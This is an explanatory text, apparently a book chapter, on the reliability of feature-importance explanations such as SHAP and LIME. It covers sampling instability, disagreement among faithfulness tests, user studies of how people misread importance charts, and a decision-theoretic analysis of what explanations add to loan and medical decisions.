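In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on the same model and case, changing only the random sampling. In one run, the top three reasons for refusing a German loan applicant were the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, the current account and credit history.

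The size of the problem varied greatly. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, two runs ranked different features first 42.9 per cent of the time. This was with one type of neural network and 100 background cases, a number common in SHAP tutorials. On two smaller datasets, with the same type of network, each case's usual top feature ranked first in about 96 to 97 per cent of runs.

The scores changed little, but small changes can reorder features that are nearly tied. Suppose two features have true scores of 12 and 11, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. About one run in four will put them in the wrong order, and two runs will give different orders more than a third of the time.

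A user can make SHAP steadier by replacing the random background cases with a few typical ones, but this changes what it computes. Hwang and colleagues compared scores from both versions with those from the full training data, which they are meant to approximate. For a decision tree on the large credit dataset, the top three features differed by more than the researchers' threshold in 89 per cent of comparisons when the background cases were typical, and in 6 per cent when they were random.

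### Equally accurate models

Even without sampling noise, two models that make the same predictions can have different explanations. Suppose a rival to the original lending model computes risk = 10 + 10b + 50ab. Both models return 10, 20 and 70 for the three kinds of applicant in the population. They differ only for borrowers with a missed payment and no debt, a kind the lender has never seen. For an applicant with both problems, compared with one who has neither, the missed payment contributes 35 and the debt 25 in the original model. In the rival, the missed payment contributes 25 and the debt 35.

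The lender cannot choose between these models by testing their accuracy on its records. In this example, conditional Shapley values avoid the conflict because they use only combinations that occur in the population. They are 37.5 and 7.5 for both models. The models still differ in their predictions for applicants with other combinations.

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared SHAP scores from four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, using only cases that all five models put in the same class. In 35.4 per cent of the 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models, the rank correlation between the two models' SHAP scores was below 0.5. For defendants whom XGBoost and logistic regression both rated high-risk, XGBoost gave most weight to prior convictions and logistic regression gave most weight to age.

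The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the logistic regression. Thackshanaramana attributes this gap to the type of model, but the study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the regression, so part of the gap may come from the difference in methods. When the study used LIME for all the models on five of the datasets, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. The models also agreed only on the predicted class, so their probabilities may have been quite different. A control experiment found perfect agreement between XGBoost models with different random seeds, but XGBoost's default settings use no random sampling, so the seed should make no difference.

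In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks of the same type, varying only the random starting weights, the order of the training data, or which units were randomly switched off during training. They compared the top features of similarly accurate networks that predicted the same class. On three tabular datasets, varying the starting weights generally gave the least overlap with each of the four attribution methods. On images, the three sources of randomness differed less in their effect.

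"Rashomon" means that many models can have nearly the same accuracy. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only an arbitrary one of these models. This is acceptable for a loan officer who wants to know what the bank's model did, because the bank uses only one model, but a scientist who wants to know which features predict default cannot rely on one model's scores.

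### Deleting the top-ranked features

Researchers most often test faithfulness by deletion. They remove features from the highest score down, run the model after each removal and measure the area under the curve of its output. The faster the output falls, the better the explanation is judged to be. For the applicant with both problems, removing the missed payment first lowers the risk from 70 to 20 and then to 10, while removing the debt first lowers it from 70 to 30 and then to 10. Methods that rank the missed payment first therefore do better, but they all get the same result, because the test uses only the order of the scores. The insertion test starts from an empty input and restores the features with the highest scores first.

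Deletion, like occlusion, creates inputs that differ from the training data, so the output may fall even if the deleted feature was unimportant. The result also depends on what replaces the feature. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that the methods' ranking under deletion changed with the replacement.

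They also proved that this happens with linear models. Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion get the best possible score if the test replaces features with zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad get it if the test adds uniform noise. This is because setting a feature to zero removes its coefficient times its value, whereas the effect of added noise depends only on the coefficient. These two groups of methods are the same ones that disagreed in the 2022 study, so the test cannot show which group is right without assuming that group's definition of importance.

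The insertion ranking was more stable, but Picard and colleagues found that 80 per cent of the methods' insertion score came from images unlike those in the training data. None of the existing replacements they tried both removed the information and kept the image natural. With language models, according to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), a method may also do worse on the tests simply because masking by its scores removes a different amount of information.

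Two sensible versions of the test can even give opposite verdicts. Comprehensiveness removes the top features and counts a large fall as good. Sufficiency keeps only the top features and counts a small fall as good. Return to the lender whose model adds 50 points if either of two fields shows a missed payment, and suppose it also adds 10 points for high debt. The applicant has all three entries, so the risk is 70. One explanation names the first field as the top feature and another names the debt:

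| Top feature | Fall if removed | Fall if only this is kept |
|---|---|---|
| First missed-payment field | 0 | 10 |
| High debt | 10 | 50 |

Comprehensiveness favours the explanation that names the debt, and sufficiency favours the one that names the missed payment. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two measures and a third, called infidelity, can each reverse the others' rankings. Infidelity makes random changes I to the input and averages the squared error of the change in output that the scores predict:

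infidelity = average of (Σ φᵢIᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that calling an explanation "faithful" does not specify what it is meant to show about the model, so evaluators have to justify their measure of faithfulness by how the explanation will be used. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which lists the principal reasons. They examined one bank's proposed procedure for choosing those reasons and found that the legal setting justified some of its choices but not others.

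*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises explanations directly for the insertion and deletion curves. Once developers do this, a high score on those curves is weaker evidence that an explanation is good in any other sense.

### Retraining, randomising and planting answers

A test called Remove and Retrain deals with unnatural inputs by training a new model on data without the top-ranked features. If accuracy falls much further than it does after removing random features, the top-ranked features were useful. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, but it takes a lot of computation because every measurement requires another round of training. It also tests the new model instead of the one being explained. If the lender deletes one of its two missed-payment fields, the new model can use the other and lose no accuracy, even if the old model relied entirely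 on the deleted field.

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two simpler checks. One replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers, and the other trains the model on shuffled labels. The explanation should change in both cases, because the altered model lacks what the original learned. Guided backpropagation, a variant of gradients that draws crisp outlines of objects, failed both checks in the evidence Sarpong and Commey collected.

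They list plain gradients, SmoothGrad, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients as passing both checks and Grad-CAM as giving mixed results, but list no results for SHAP or LIME. The outcome also depends on the network and the software. A pass is hard to judge for methods that multiply by pixel values, because the outline of the picture can show through regardless of the network's weights. Passing is also a low bar, because a program that turned the weights into meaningless numbers would pass the first check.

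Researchers can also test a method on a model that they have trained to rely on a known feature. For example, they might add a particular word to the training texts of one class, confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether the method ranks it near the top. They need to confirm this because a model may solve an artificial task in a way they did not intend. In the earlier blood pressure example, age was unrelated to the disease, but the model used it, so a test that expected a score of zero for age would reject a faithful explanation. These tests also cannot settle how to divide an interaction between features. In the lending model, several divisions are correct even though we know the whole formula.

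The table puts these results beside those from earlier sections:

| Test | Better results | Worse results |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, linear model, features set to zero | Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion | Gradient, SmoothGrad |
| Deletion, linear model, noise added | Gradient, SmoothGrad | Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion |
| Random weights | Gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
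| Finding a verb's subject, Llama-3.2-1B | AttnLRP | Gradient, gradient × input |
| Finding planted facts, Qwen3-8B | DeltaTrace | The six other methods tested |
| Effect of a small change, tabular data | Gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME on some tasks | SHAP, Integrated Gradients |

No method does well throughout. These tests also assume that everyone involved is honest, whereas people can manipulate explanations without changing the predictions.

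### Replies to disagreement

Averaging reduces sampling noise. The average of five independent runs typically has less than half the error of one run. Averaging across methods is harder to defend, because a slope and a Shapley value measure different things and their mean measures neither. Averaging across models describes a group of models, which may be what a scientist wants but doesn't explain the one the bank uses. Apicella and colleagues advise people who do this to report the spread as well, for example how often each feature ranked near the top.

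The spread between explanations can also serve as a warning that another model may explain the case differently. Thackshanaramana averages the correlations between several models' explanations of one case. When the average for four models was above 0.7, a fifth model's explanation agreed with them 89.2 per cent of the time, compared with 34.1 per cent when the average was below 0.5.

In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) instead change how the model is trained, penalising it both for wrong predictions and for disagreement between plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. On a housing dataset, this raised the pairwise rank agreement between those two methods from 87 to 96 per cent. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training, rose from 56 to 79 per cent. On an electricity dataset, the model lost less than two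 percentage points of accuracy.

The penalty probably works by making the model closer to linear, so that the slope at the case is closer to the average slope along the path. This removes some of the curves and interactions that the methods treat differently. The model does become simpler, but Schwarzschild and colleagues say that consensus does not inherently make a model more interpretable. The bank also now has a different model, so it learns nothing about the old model from the new agreement.

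Sarpong and Commey turn their call to report assumptions into a checklist of ten items:

1. the model and the output explained
2. what counts as a feature and how the display alters the scores
3. the reference
4. the value function, or how the method perturbs the input
5. the path or sampling strategy
6. which axioms hold
7. the number of samples, random seeds and remaining error
8. the result of a randomisation check
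9. a measure of faithfulness or stability
10. known weaknesses in this setting

This reply is the most useful because it lets a reader work out why two explanations differ. It is a proposal written for researchers, not an agreed standard. A loan officer could use a shorter version beside the chart, such as "compared with all applicants; the top reason was the same in nine runs out of ten".

### Is agreement evidence of correctness?

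When two independent procedures estimate the same quantity, agreement between them is good evidence that the software has computed it correctly. If KernelSHAP and sampling feature orders give the same scores with the same background cases, a programming error or a large sampling error is unlikely.

Agreement between methods is much weaker evidence that the explanation answers the user's question, because methods can fail in the same way. For the applicant with a missed payment in both fields, occlusion gives each field 0, as explained earlier. If the model computes the 50 points as 50(a₁ + a₂ − a₁a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the two fields, the gradient also gives each field 0. But erasing both fields at once lowers the risk by 50 points, so an officer who trusted the two methods would wrongly conclude that missed payments played no part in the prediction.

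## What do people take the scores to mean?

Most people can read a feature importance chart, but many also draw conclusions that the chart doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested both in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, an online study of 200 people in the United Kingdom, about four-fifths of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw four kinds of explanation for models that predicted a person's risk of disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). For each explanation, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other.

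| Explanation | Judged the settled statement correctly | What the open statement was about |
|---|---|---|
| Bar chart of feature importance | 68% | Whether raising a feature raises the risk |
| Plot of the prediction as two features vary | 85% | Whether those two features matter most |
| Smallest change that would alter the prediction | 53% | Whether the features in that change matter most |
| The model itself, as a formula or tree | 50% | The combined effect of several features |

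The right answer to every open statement was "cannot infer". For the smallest change, 39 per cent of participants gave that answer, significantly more than for each of the other three explanations. Participants rated the bar chart and the plot as the easiest to understand.

The bars showed global importance and had no signs, so a long bar for BMI meant only that the model relied heavily on BMI overall. Most participants still thought they could tell from the chart whether raising someone's BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk. Some may have relied on the common knowledge that a high BMI is bad for health, which could have led them to the right answer about the model even though the chart didn't contain it.

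A local chart with signs shows whether a feature raised or lowered this prediction, but people tend to misread that as advice. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants usually understood the ranking of the features and their effects on the current prediction. But four also thought the scores showed which way to change each feature. One reasoned that three features had negative scores, so their values must be low and "we need to increase them". As in the earlier x² example, a negative score doesn't imply that a feature's value is low or that it should be increased.

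This mistake is very common. In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked participants what would happen to a predicted house price if a certain feature increased. Nobody can work this out from SHAP scores alone, but 91 per cent of participants expected the price to rise or fall in line with the scores. Collaris and colleagues suspect that participants relied on common sense, such as the belief that more crime makes a house cheaper. If so, they were confusing what happens in the housing market with what the model computes.

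People misread other explanations in similar ways. *Explanation Navigator* also used curves that show how the prediction for one person changes as a single feature varies. These curves do show the effect of raising or lowering a feature, but every participant also tried to work out the ranking of the features from the curves' slope or shape, and the ranking can't be read reliably that way.

### What data scientists took on trust

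Training in machine learning doesn't prevent these problems. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP on a model built from decision trees. The other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature. Its charts show the model's actual terms, so it doesn't need a separate explanation method.

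The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they had changed the age of some high earners to 38, the average age, which made the model's predictions jump at 38. Four of the 11 participants noticed. Another said they weren't sure why 38 had such a strong effect, but that the chart clearly showed it and it "makes sense". Only one person noticed that the data listed the same type of employer under three different names. There were two other faults, so the 11 participants had 44 chances between them to notice one, and they did so 11 times. Their average confidence in their understanding of the charts was 5.6 out of 7.

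Some participants trusted the tools because other people used them. One admitted not fully understanding what SHAP values were, but assumed that such a popular tool showed them for a reason. Two others made little use of the charts. One of them had lost confidence in SHAP after failing to understand how it calculated the scores.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and tools, and asked what the axes of the charts represented. For local explanations, only 5.6 per cent described the score axis accurately, and another 16.4 per cent gave a partly accurate description. A further 23.4 per cent just repeated the axis label. The remaining 54.6 per cent didn't understand the chart, and often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the true answers.

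About half the participants saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had noticed something. But they were about as confident as the others that the explanations were reasonable, and they rated the model just as ready for use. Few people in either group voiced suspicion of the data, the model or the tool.

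People who used the additive model read the charts more accurately than people who used SHAP, and found the work less demanding. This may be because the additive model's charts are easier to read, but the two groups were also looking at different models. Participants with more machine learning experience read the charts better and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

### Predicting what the model will do

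Reading a chart correctly is only a first step towards understanding the model. Forward simulation is a more demanding test, in which people see a new case and predict the model's output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a variant called counterfactual simulation, in which people see the output for one case and predict the output after the input changes. In both tests, the right answer is whatever the model returns, even if the model is wrong. For example, someone who predicts that the lender's model will reject a safe borrower is correct if it does.

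Forward simulation can be too easy if the scores are on the screen. Suppose the lender calls any risk above 50 per cent "high". An officer who sees the average of 25 and the interventional scores of 32.5 and 12.5 can add them up to get 70 and answer "high" without knowing anything about how the model treats missed payments or debt. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, describe the same problem with images. If a bird detector's heatmap always highlights the top half of the picture when the model detects a bird and the bottom half when it doesn't, people can get every answer right without learning which features the model uses. It is fairer to show people the scores during practice and remove them for the test.

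Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, tested people with and without the scores on screen. Each case had five features, and the model chose between two labels, such as high-quality and low-quality wine. They first asked 20 students to think aloud. Without scores, the students learned which features usually seemed to matter and ignored the rest. With signed scores, shown as bars, they added up the bars for each label, often looking only at the longest.

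A third display showed only the scores that supported the model's prediction and set the others to zero. The students had to work out which label each bar favoured. Some remembered which label high or low values of a feature usually went with, and added up the bars accordingly. Others looked at the features with the longest bars and tried to recall a similar earlier case. A few learned patterns in the bars alone, such as "if this bar is longer than that one, it's the first label", which is a poor strategy because it ignores the features' values. Some students became confused and stopped using the scores.

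In the main experiment, 335 people practised on 10 cases and then predicted the model's label for 36 more, and they did this twice. The groups that were given scores saw them on screen for half of the 36 cases. Bin Rawshan and colleagues had already excluded 165 people who failed a comprehension check, so the results describe people who understood the display at least moderately well. With the scores on screen, people who had signed scores did significantly better than people who never had any, and slightly better than people who had only the supporting scores.

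The cases without scores on screen give better evidence that people learned about the model. People who had practised with either kind of score generally did better on these cases too than people who had never seen any scores, although the results varied among the three datasets. But the groups with scores also predicted each practice case twice, once before seeing the scores and once after, so some of their advantage may have come from the extra practice.

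Bin Rawshan and colleagues inferred each person's strategy by fitting simple models of memory and reasoning to their answers. When only the supporting scores were on screen, the strategy that ignores the scores fitted best in 22 to 35 per cent of sessions, depending on the dataset. Adding up the bars was the most common strategy, at 37 to 39 per cent, and the most accurate. Among people who had practised with signed scores, only 32 to 65 per cent, depending on the dataset, kept reasoning this way once the scores disappeared. These figures are rough because each session's strategy was inferred from only 18 answers.

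Less evidence supports heatmaps. Im and colleagues asked people with machine learning experience to predict whether a model that detected buses and trains would change its answer after the researchers blurred a large part of the photograph. Participants were right 56.9 per cent of the time without heatmaps, and averaged between 58.3 and 68.1 per cent with them, depending on the type of heatmap. None of these averages differed significantly from 56.9 per cent, though the study was too small to detect a modest improvement. The highest average was for an artificial heatmap that the researchers had designed to reveal the answer.

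The heatmaps may also have distracted people from a simple pattern. If the model found no bus or train in the original photograph, blurring didn't change its answer. When Im and colleagues asked participants how the model worked, 83.3 per cent of those without heatmaps mentioned this, compared with 12.5 per cent of those who had seen SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM heatmaps. Some people who had seen heatmaps offered more elaborate theories, such as that the model had trouble with vehicles at certain angles. The groups were small, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

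### Bars, waterfalls and force plots

SHAP software can draw the same scores in several ways. In a bar chart, every bar starts from the same zero line. In a waterfall plot, each bar starts where the previous one ended, so the loan applicant's chart would begin at the average of 25, rise to 57.5 with the missed payment and reach 70 with the debt. A force plot puts all the bars in one horizontal strip, with those that raise the prediction on one side and those that lower it on the other. The waterfall and force plots are meant to show that the scores add up to the prediction.

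Collaris and colleagues compared the three in two online experiments with 546 people in total. Each person saw two types of chart, one for each of two houses, and answered nine questions about each. The questions covered which features mattered most, whether a feature raised or lowered the price, and what several features added up to. The statistical model from the first experiment implies these chances that a typical participant would answer correctly:

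| Question | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features matter most | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Whether a feature raises or lowers the price | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| What features add up to | 49% | 56% | 40% |

The force plot was worst overall, and participants also found it less informative. The differences between the bar chart and the waterfall plot in the table are not statistically significant, even for the questions about adding up, where the waterfall plot should have had an advantage. The low figures in the last two rows are partly due to the questions themselves. Two questions in the second row asked what would happen if a feature increased, which the scores can't show. One question in the third row asked for the smallest set of features that would push the price above a certain level, and many people missed the word "smallest".

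In the second experiment, Collaris and colleagues tried to fix awkward features of the designs. They turned the waterfall plot round so that people could read it from top to bottom, and moved the force plot's positive scores to the right. Neither change clearly helped. People's visual skills and knowledge of AI made little difference to which chart worked best.

Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend bar charts because they are simpler and people understood them about as well as waterfall plots. This is sensible, but the case against the waterfall plot is weak. When people saw it second, they did slightly better with it than with the bar chart on the two harder types of question. The force plot's disadvantage also appeared mostly among people who saw it first, which suggests that practice with another chart helps. All the questions concerned house prices, so other tasks might give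 different results. Warning people about what the scores can't show probably matters more than the choice of chart, since people made the mistake about raising a feature whichever chart they used.

### Feeling informed

People often think they understand how a bicycle works until somebody asks them to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who use SHAP scores. They asked 40 people under supervision and 107 online to imagine they were private lenders. Participants saw a table of 16 loan applications, each with a predicted risk of default. Red cells marked values that raised the predicted risk above the average of 32 per cent, and blue cells marked values that lowered it. They could also bring up more applications or invent their own to see what the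 model would predict.

They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several stages. A rating of 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the features, and 7 meant they also understood the effects of individual values and possible interactions.

| Stage | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without scores | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the scores | 4.60 | 4.75 |
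| After explaining the model in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the model's output for new cases | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. Six asked which of five ranges the predicted risk would fall in, and two asked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. Guessing would give 1.86 right answers on average. The supervised group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66, so both had learned a little about the model. After seeing their results, the online participants rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any scores.

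Everyone saw the scores before taking the test, so Chromik and colleagues can't say how much the scores contributed to those results. A hard test might also lower people's ratings whatever they had been studying. But the ratings after exploring the scores were clearly too high. Researchers who only asked users, or clinicians, at that point how well they understood the model would have concluded that the explanations worked.

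Six of the supervised participants thought aloud, and their comments suggest what went wrong. They noticed that features interacted, but often misjudged how much. Some made up rules from a few cases, for example that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk, and missed the effect of another feature. Some assumed that more dependants would always push the risk in the same direction, and called the model illogical when that didn't happen. Participants in *XALIGN* (2026), which tested a different tool, also said they could see which features were important, but that interactions made it harder to understand why the model had made a particular prediction.

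Confidence is still a useful sign of whether someone can read the chart. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people who felt they understood the charts tended to answer more questions about them correctly, with a correlation of 0.49. Xuan and colleagues also found that people who correctly judged what an explanation showed were more confident than people who got it wrong. But for the statement that the importance chart did not settle, the people who got it wrong were more confident. A loan officer who feels sure of what the chart shows may therefore be right about which bar is longest but wrong about what would happen if the applicant paid off a debt.

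Asking people to explain the model in their own words may reduce this overconfidence, but only if they make an effort. It lowered the ratings of the supervised group, who spent about 11 minutes on it, but had no significant effect on the online group, who spent about 7. Seeing their test results lowered the ratings of both groups. Most participants said the whole procedure had helped them judge their own understanding. A bank could similarly have loan officers predict the model's output for a few applicants, then show them the answers, before they use its explanations at work.

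## How could such an explanation improve a judgement?

An explanation improves a judgement if it leads someone to a better decision than they would have reached from the case and the prediction alone. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to work out how large that improvement could be. They describe a decision by four things:

- State: the unknown fact that matters, such as whether the applicant will default.
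- Action: what the decision-maker can do, such as lend or refuse.
- Utility: a number for how good each action turns out to be in each state.
- Signal: what the decision-maker sees before acting, such as the features, the prediction and perhaps an explanation.

The calculation also needs to know how often each signal occurs together with each state, which researchers estimate from past cases.

Suppose our lender earns $100 on a loan that the borrower repays, loses $200 on a default and earns nothing by refusing. Lending then pays on average if the probability of default is below one third. Suppose also that the model is well calibrated, so that its predicted risks match the real ones:

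| Applicant | Share of population | Probability of default | Average earnings from lending | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 50% | 10% | $70 | Lend |
| High debt only | 30% | 20% | $40 | Lend |
| Both problems | 20% | 70% | −$110 | Refuse |

An ideal reasoner who sees the features takes the best action for each applicant and earns 0.5 × 70 + 0.3 × 40 = $47 per applicant. An ideal reasoner who knows only that 25 per cent of applicants default does best by lending to everyone, which earns 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 200 = $25 per applicant.

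### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

Now add a chart of importance scores to the features and the prediction. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner does no better with it:

1. The software computes the explanation from the features and the prediction by a fixed rule, so two applicants with the same features and prediction get the same explanation.
2. The explanation therefore can't separate the safer from the riskier applicants within such a group. For anyone who already has the features and the prediction, the probability of default stays the same.
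3. The best action depends only on that probability and the utilities, so it stays the same too.
4. If the best action is the same for every applicant, so are the average earnings.

In symbols, with R for the average utility that an ideal reasoner gets from a set of signals,

R(features, prediction, explanation) = R(features, prediction)

The formal proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that if one signal can be computed from another, the first is never worth more than the second. In our example, every applicant with both problems gets interventional scores of 32.5 and 12.5, and the lender earns $47 with or without the chart. Random sampling in the software doesn't change this, because the sampling noise is unrelated to who defaults.

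By the same argument, the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who has all of the model's inputs, because such a reasoner already knows exactly how often each kind of applicant defaults. Real loan officers don't know this, and they have limited time, attention and memory. Any benefit from the explanation must come from these limits. However, the proof assumes that the features are visible. If the screen shows only "70 per cent", a chart that includes a missed payment gives the officer new information about the applicant.

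### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues define three quantities, which researchers can estimate at different stages of a study.

The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain by using the information about individual cases. In our example it is 47 − 25 = $22. It depends on the decision, not the explanation, so researchers can calculate it before choosing a method. If every group of applicants had a risk of default between 20 and 30 per cent, the best policy would be to lend to everyone, and the theoretic value would be zero because no explanation could improve on that policy.

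The human-complementary value is the part of the possible gain that people's decisions don't already capture. Suppose an officer who sees the forms and predictions, but no charts, refuses everyone with high debt. An ideal reasoner who saw only the officer's decisions would lend where the officer lends. It would also refuse where the officer refuses, because 40 per cent of those applicants would default, and it would earn $35 per applicant. The human-complementary value is therefore $47 − $35 = $12, all of it from applicants with high debt but no missed payment.

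The human-complementary value measures the information missing from the officer's decisions. An officer who got every decision exactly backwards would lose money, but the value would still be zero, because an ideal reasoner could reverse the decisions and earn the full $47.

The behavioural value is the change in people's average result when they get the explanation. Researchers measure it by giving the explanation to a randomly chosen group. For an applicant with high debt and no missed payment, the interventional scores are −10 for the payment record and +5 for the debt, so the chart shows the good record outweighing the debt. If officers who see such charts start lending to half of these applicants, they earn an extra 0.15 × 40 = $6 per applicant, half of the possible $12. If they also started lending to half of the applicants with both problems, they would lose 0.1 × 110 = $11, and the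 behavioural value would be −$5.

The behavioural value can also be larger than the theoretic value. An officer who refuses everyone earns nothing, so an explanation that led to the best decisions would be worth $47, compared with a theoretic value of $22. Guo and colleagues consider such a gap a sign of a badly designed task. Telling the officer that three in four applicants repay would alone have been worth $25.

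An explanation can be informative without adding to what its user already knows. Suppose the screen shows only the name of the feature with the largest score, without its sign. That feature is debt for applicants with neither problem and payment record for everyone else. Someone who saw only that name could earn $35, $10 more than by lending to everyone. But the officer who refuses everyone with high debt already separates the same two groups, so the name adds no information to those decisions. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment on product reviews and found that most of its explanations likewise contained almost no information that was missing from people's own decisions.

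They also analysed the decision to carry out an invasive biopsy after a chest X-ray. A biopsy that finds disease has a utility of 1, a biopsy on a healthy patient has 0, and no biopsy has 0.5. Because no two X-rays are the same, they grouped similar ones before estimating how often each group had the disease. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the utility a doctor could get without looking at the X-ray. LIME and SHAP explanations by themselves contained less information than examples of similar patients, and all of them were worth far less than 0.12, so a doctor would still have to get most of the information from the X-ray. The doctors' decisions came from a rule applied to radiology reports, so the figures are estimates of what is possible, not of how doctors respond.

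### What a person might notice

Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of limit on people's judgement that an explanation might ease. First, people may perceive the features imprecisely, and the scores may give them the relevant facts with less effort. Second, people may know the facts but choose inconsistently, in which case they could compare the scores with their own understanding to estimate whether the prediction is right, and weight it accordingly. Someone who knew nothing about how the features relate to the outcome could not use the scores in either way. They would need an explanation that states something directly useful, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

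A person might notice that the model used a feature that should not count. For example, a radiologist might see that a lung cancer model's heatmap highlights an artefact outside the lung. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives this example but describes such discoveries as rare. When a model makes a mistake for a plausible reason, nothing in the explanation looks odd. A model can also be right when the explanation looks wrong, as with the blood pressure model that correctly gave all the importance to a patient's age.

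Even a real warning sign may not justify overruling the model. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and its heatmap looks odd for 8 of the right predictions and 6 of the wrong ones. An odd heatmap is a real warning sign here, because it appears with 30 per cent of the wrong predictions and 10 per cent of the right ones. But someone who reversed all 14 predictions would correct six errors and introduce eight. It would be better to examine those 14 cases more closely, which takes time and the skill to solve them without the model.

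A person might also notice that the model lacks a fact. The officer in the earlier example knows that a missed payment was the bank's own booking error. The score is useful because it prompts the officer to correct the entry, but its size is a poor guide to what the prediction should have been. Subtracting the score of 32.5 from 70 gives a risk of 37.5%, which is above one third, so the officer would refuse the loan. Correcting the entry and running the model again gives a risk of 20%, at which lending would earn $40 on average.

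Sometimes the form has no field for the missing fact, such as that the applicant starts a better job next week. An ideal reasoner would combine this fact with the features without help, but a real officer might find that easier after seeing that the model relied heavily on current income. Researchers often don't know which private facts people have, so Guo and colleagues suggest checking whether an ideal reasoner does better when given people's decisions as well as the model's features. If it does, people have information that the model lacks, and the limit on what they could achieve is higher.

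Finally, an explanation might help a person notice evidence they had overlooked. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) imagine a child who has only seen big dogs and mistakes a very small one for a rat. The model answers "dog" and highlights part of the picture. The child looks there, recognises a dog's face and learns that dogs can be small. This works because the child already knows what a dog's face looks like. A user without the relevant knowledge might take the highlighting as a sign that the model is competent, and follow its advice even when it is wrong.

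### Does the user have to be able to check the answer?

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they let people verify the model's answer. Their main example is a maze where the user must decide whether any path leads to the exit. Finding a path is slow, but if the model answers "yes" and draws one, the user can check it by tracing the line. Many problems in computer science are similarly hard to solve but easy to check. The check can be one-sided, since a path drawn through a wall doesn't prove that no other path exists.

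Highlighting part of the input can help users check a prediction in one task but not in another. Suppose a model predicts that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence stating this in a trusted encyclopedia. The user can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. But if a model classifies a film review as positive and highlights "the special effects wowed me", the user still has to read the whole review. The phrase favours a positive rating, but the reviewer might go on to call the film terrible.

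Importance scores usually resemble the film review. A loan officer who reads that a missed payment added 32.5 points still can't confirm that the applicant will default. The outcome also depends partly on chance, so nobody could confirm it on the day of the decision.

Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 experimental tasks. In five of them, the explanation let people check the model's prediction, and in all five the person and model together did better than either alone. None of these five explanations consisted of feature importance scores. In the other 24 tasks, where the explanation did not allow checking, the person and model together did better than either alone in three, but in those three they also did so when people saw only predictions and confidence levels. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public,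 so it is not an independent test of their theory.

They conclude that faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. A path through a maze is useful even if the model found its answer another way, while a faithful list of a thousand coefficients may be useless. Faithfulness still matters to a developer who wants to fix the model.

Guo and colleagues reply that verifiability is the right test only if an explanation has to reveal the answer directly. An explanation can also help people make better use of information they already have. For example, a notice that the model is often wrong contains no information about the particular case, but it may lead an expert to rely on knowledge that the model lacks. Similarly, in the booking error example, the long bar shows the officer which entry to correct, even though it doesn't verify the prediction.

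This reply shows that verification isn't strictly necessary, but it doesn't show that such benefits are common. The two positions are also closer than they look, because Fok and Weld accept that scores can expose a serious flaw and treat verifiability as a matter of degree. They expect a drawing of 90 per cent of the path through a maze to help, for example, because it makes checking easier. For importance scores, it is still sensible to ask first how easily a user can check the answer, because a user who can't check it needs some other knowledge to make the decision.

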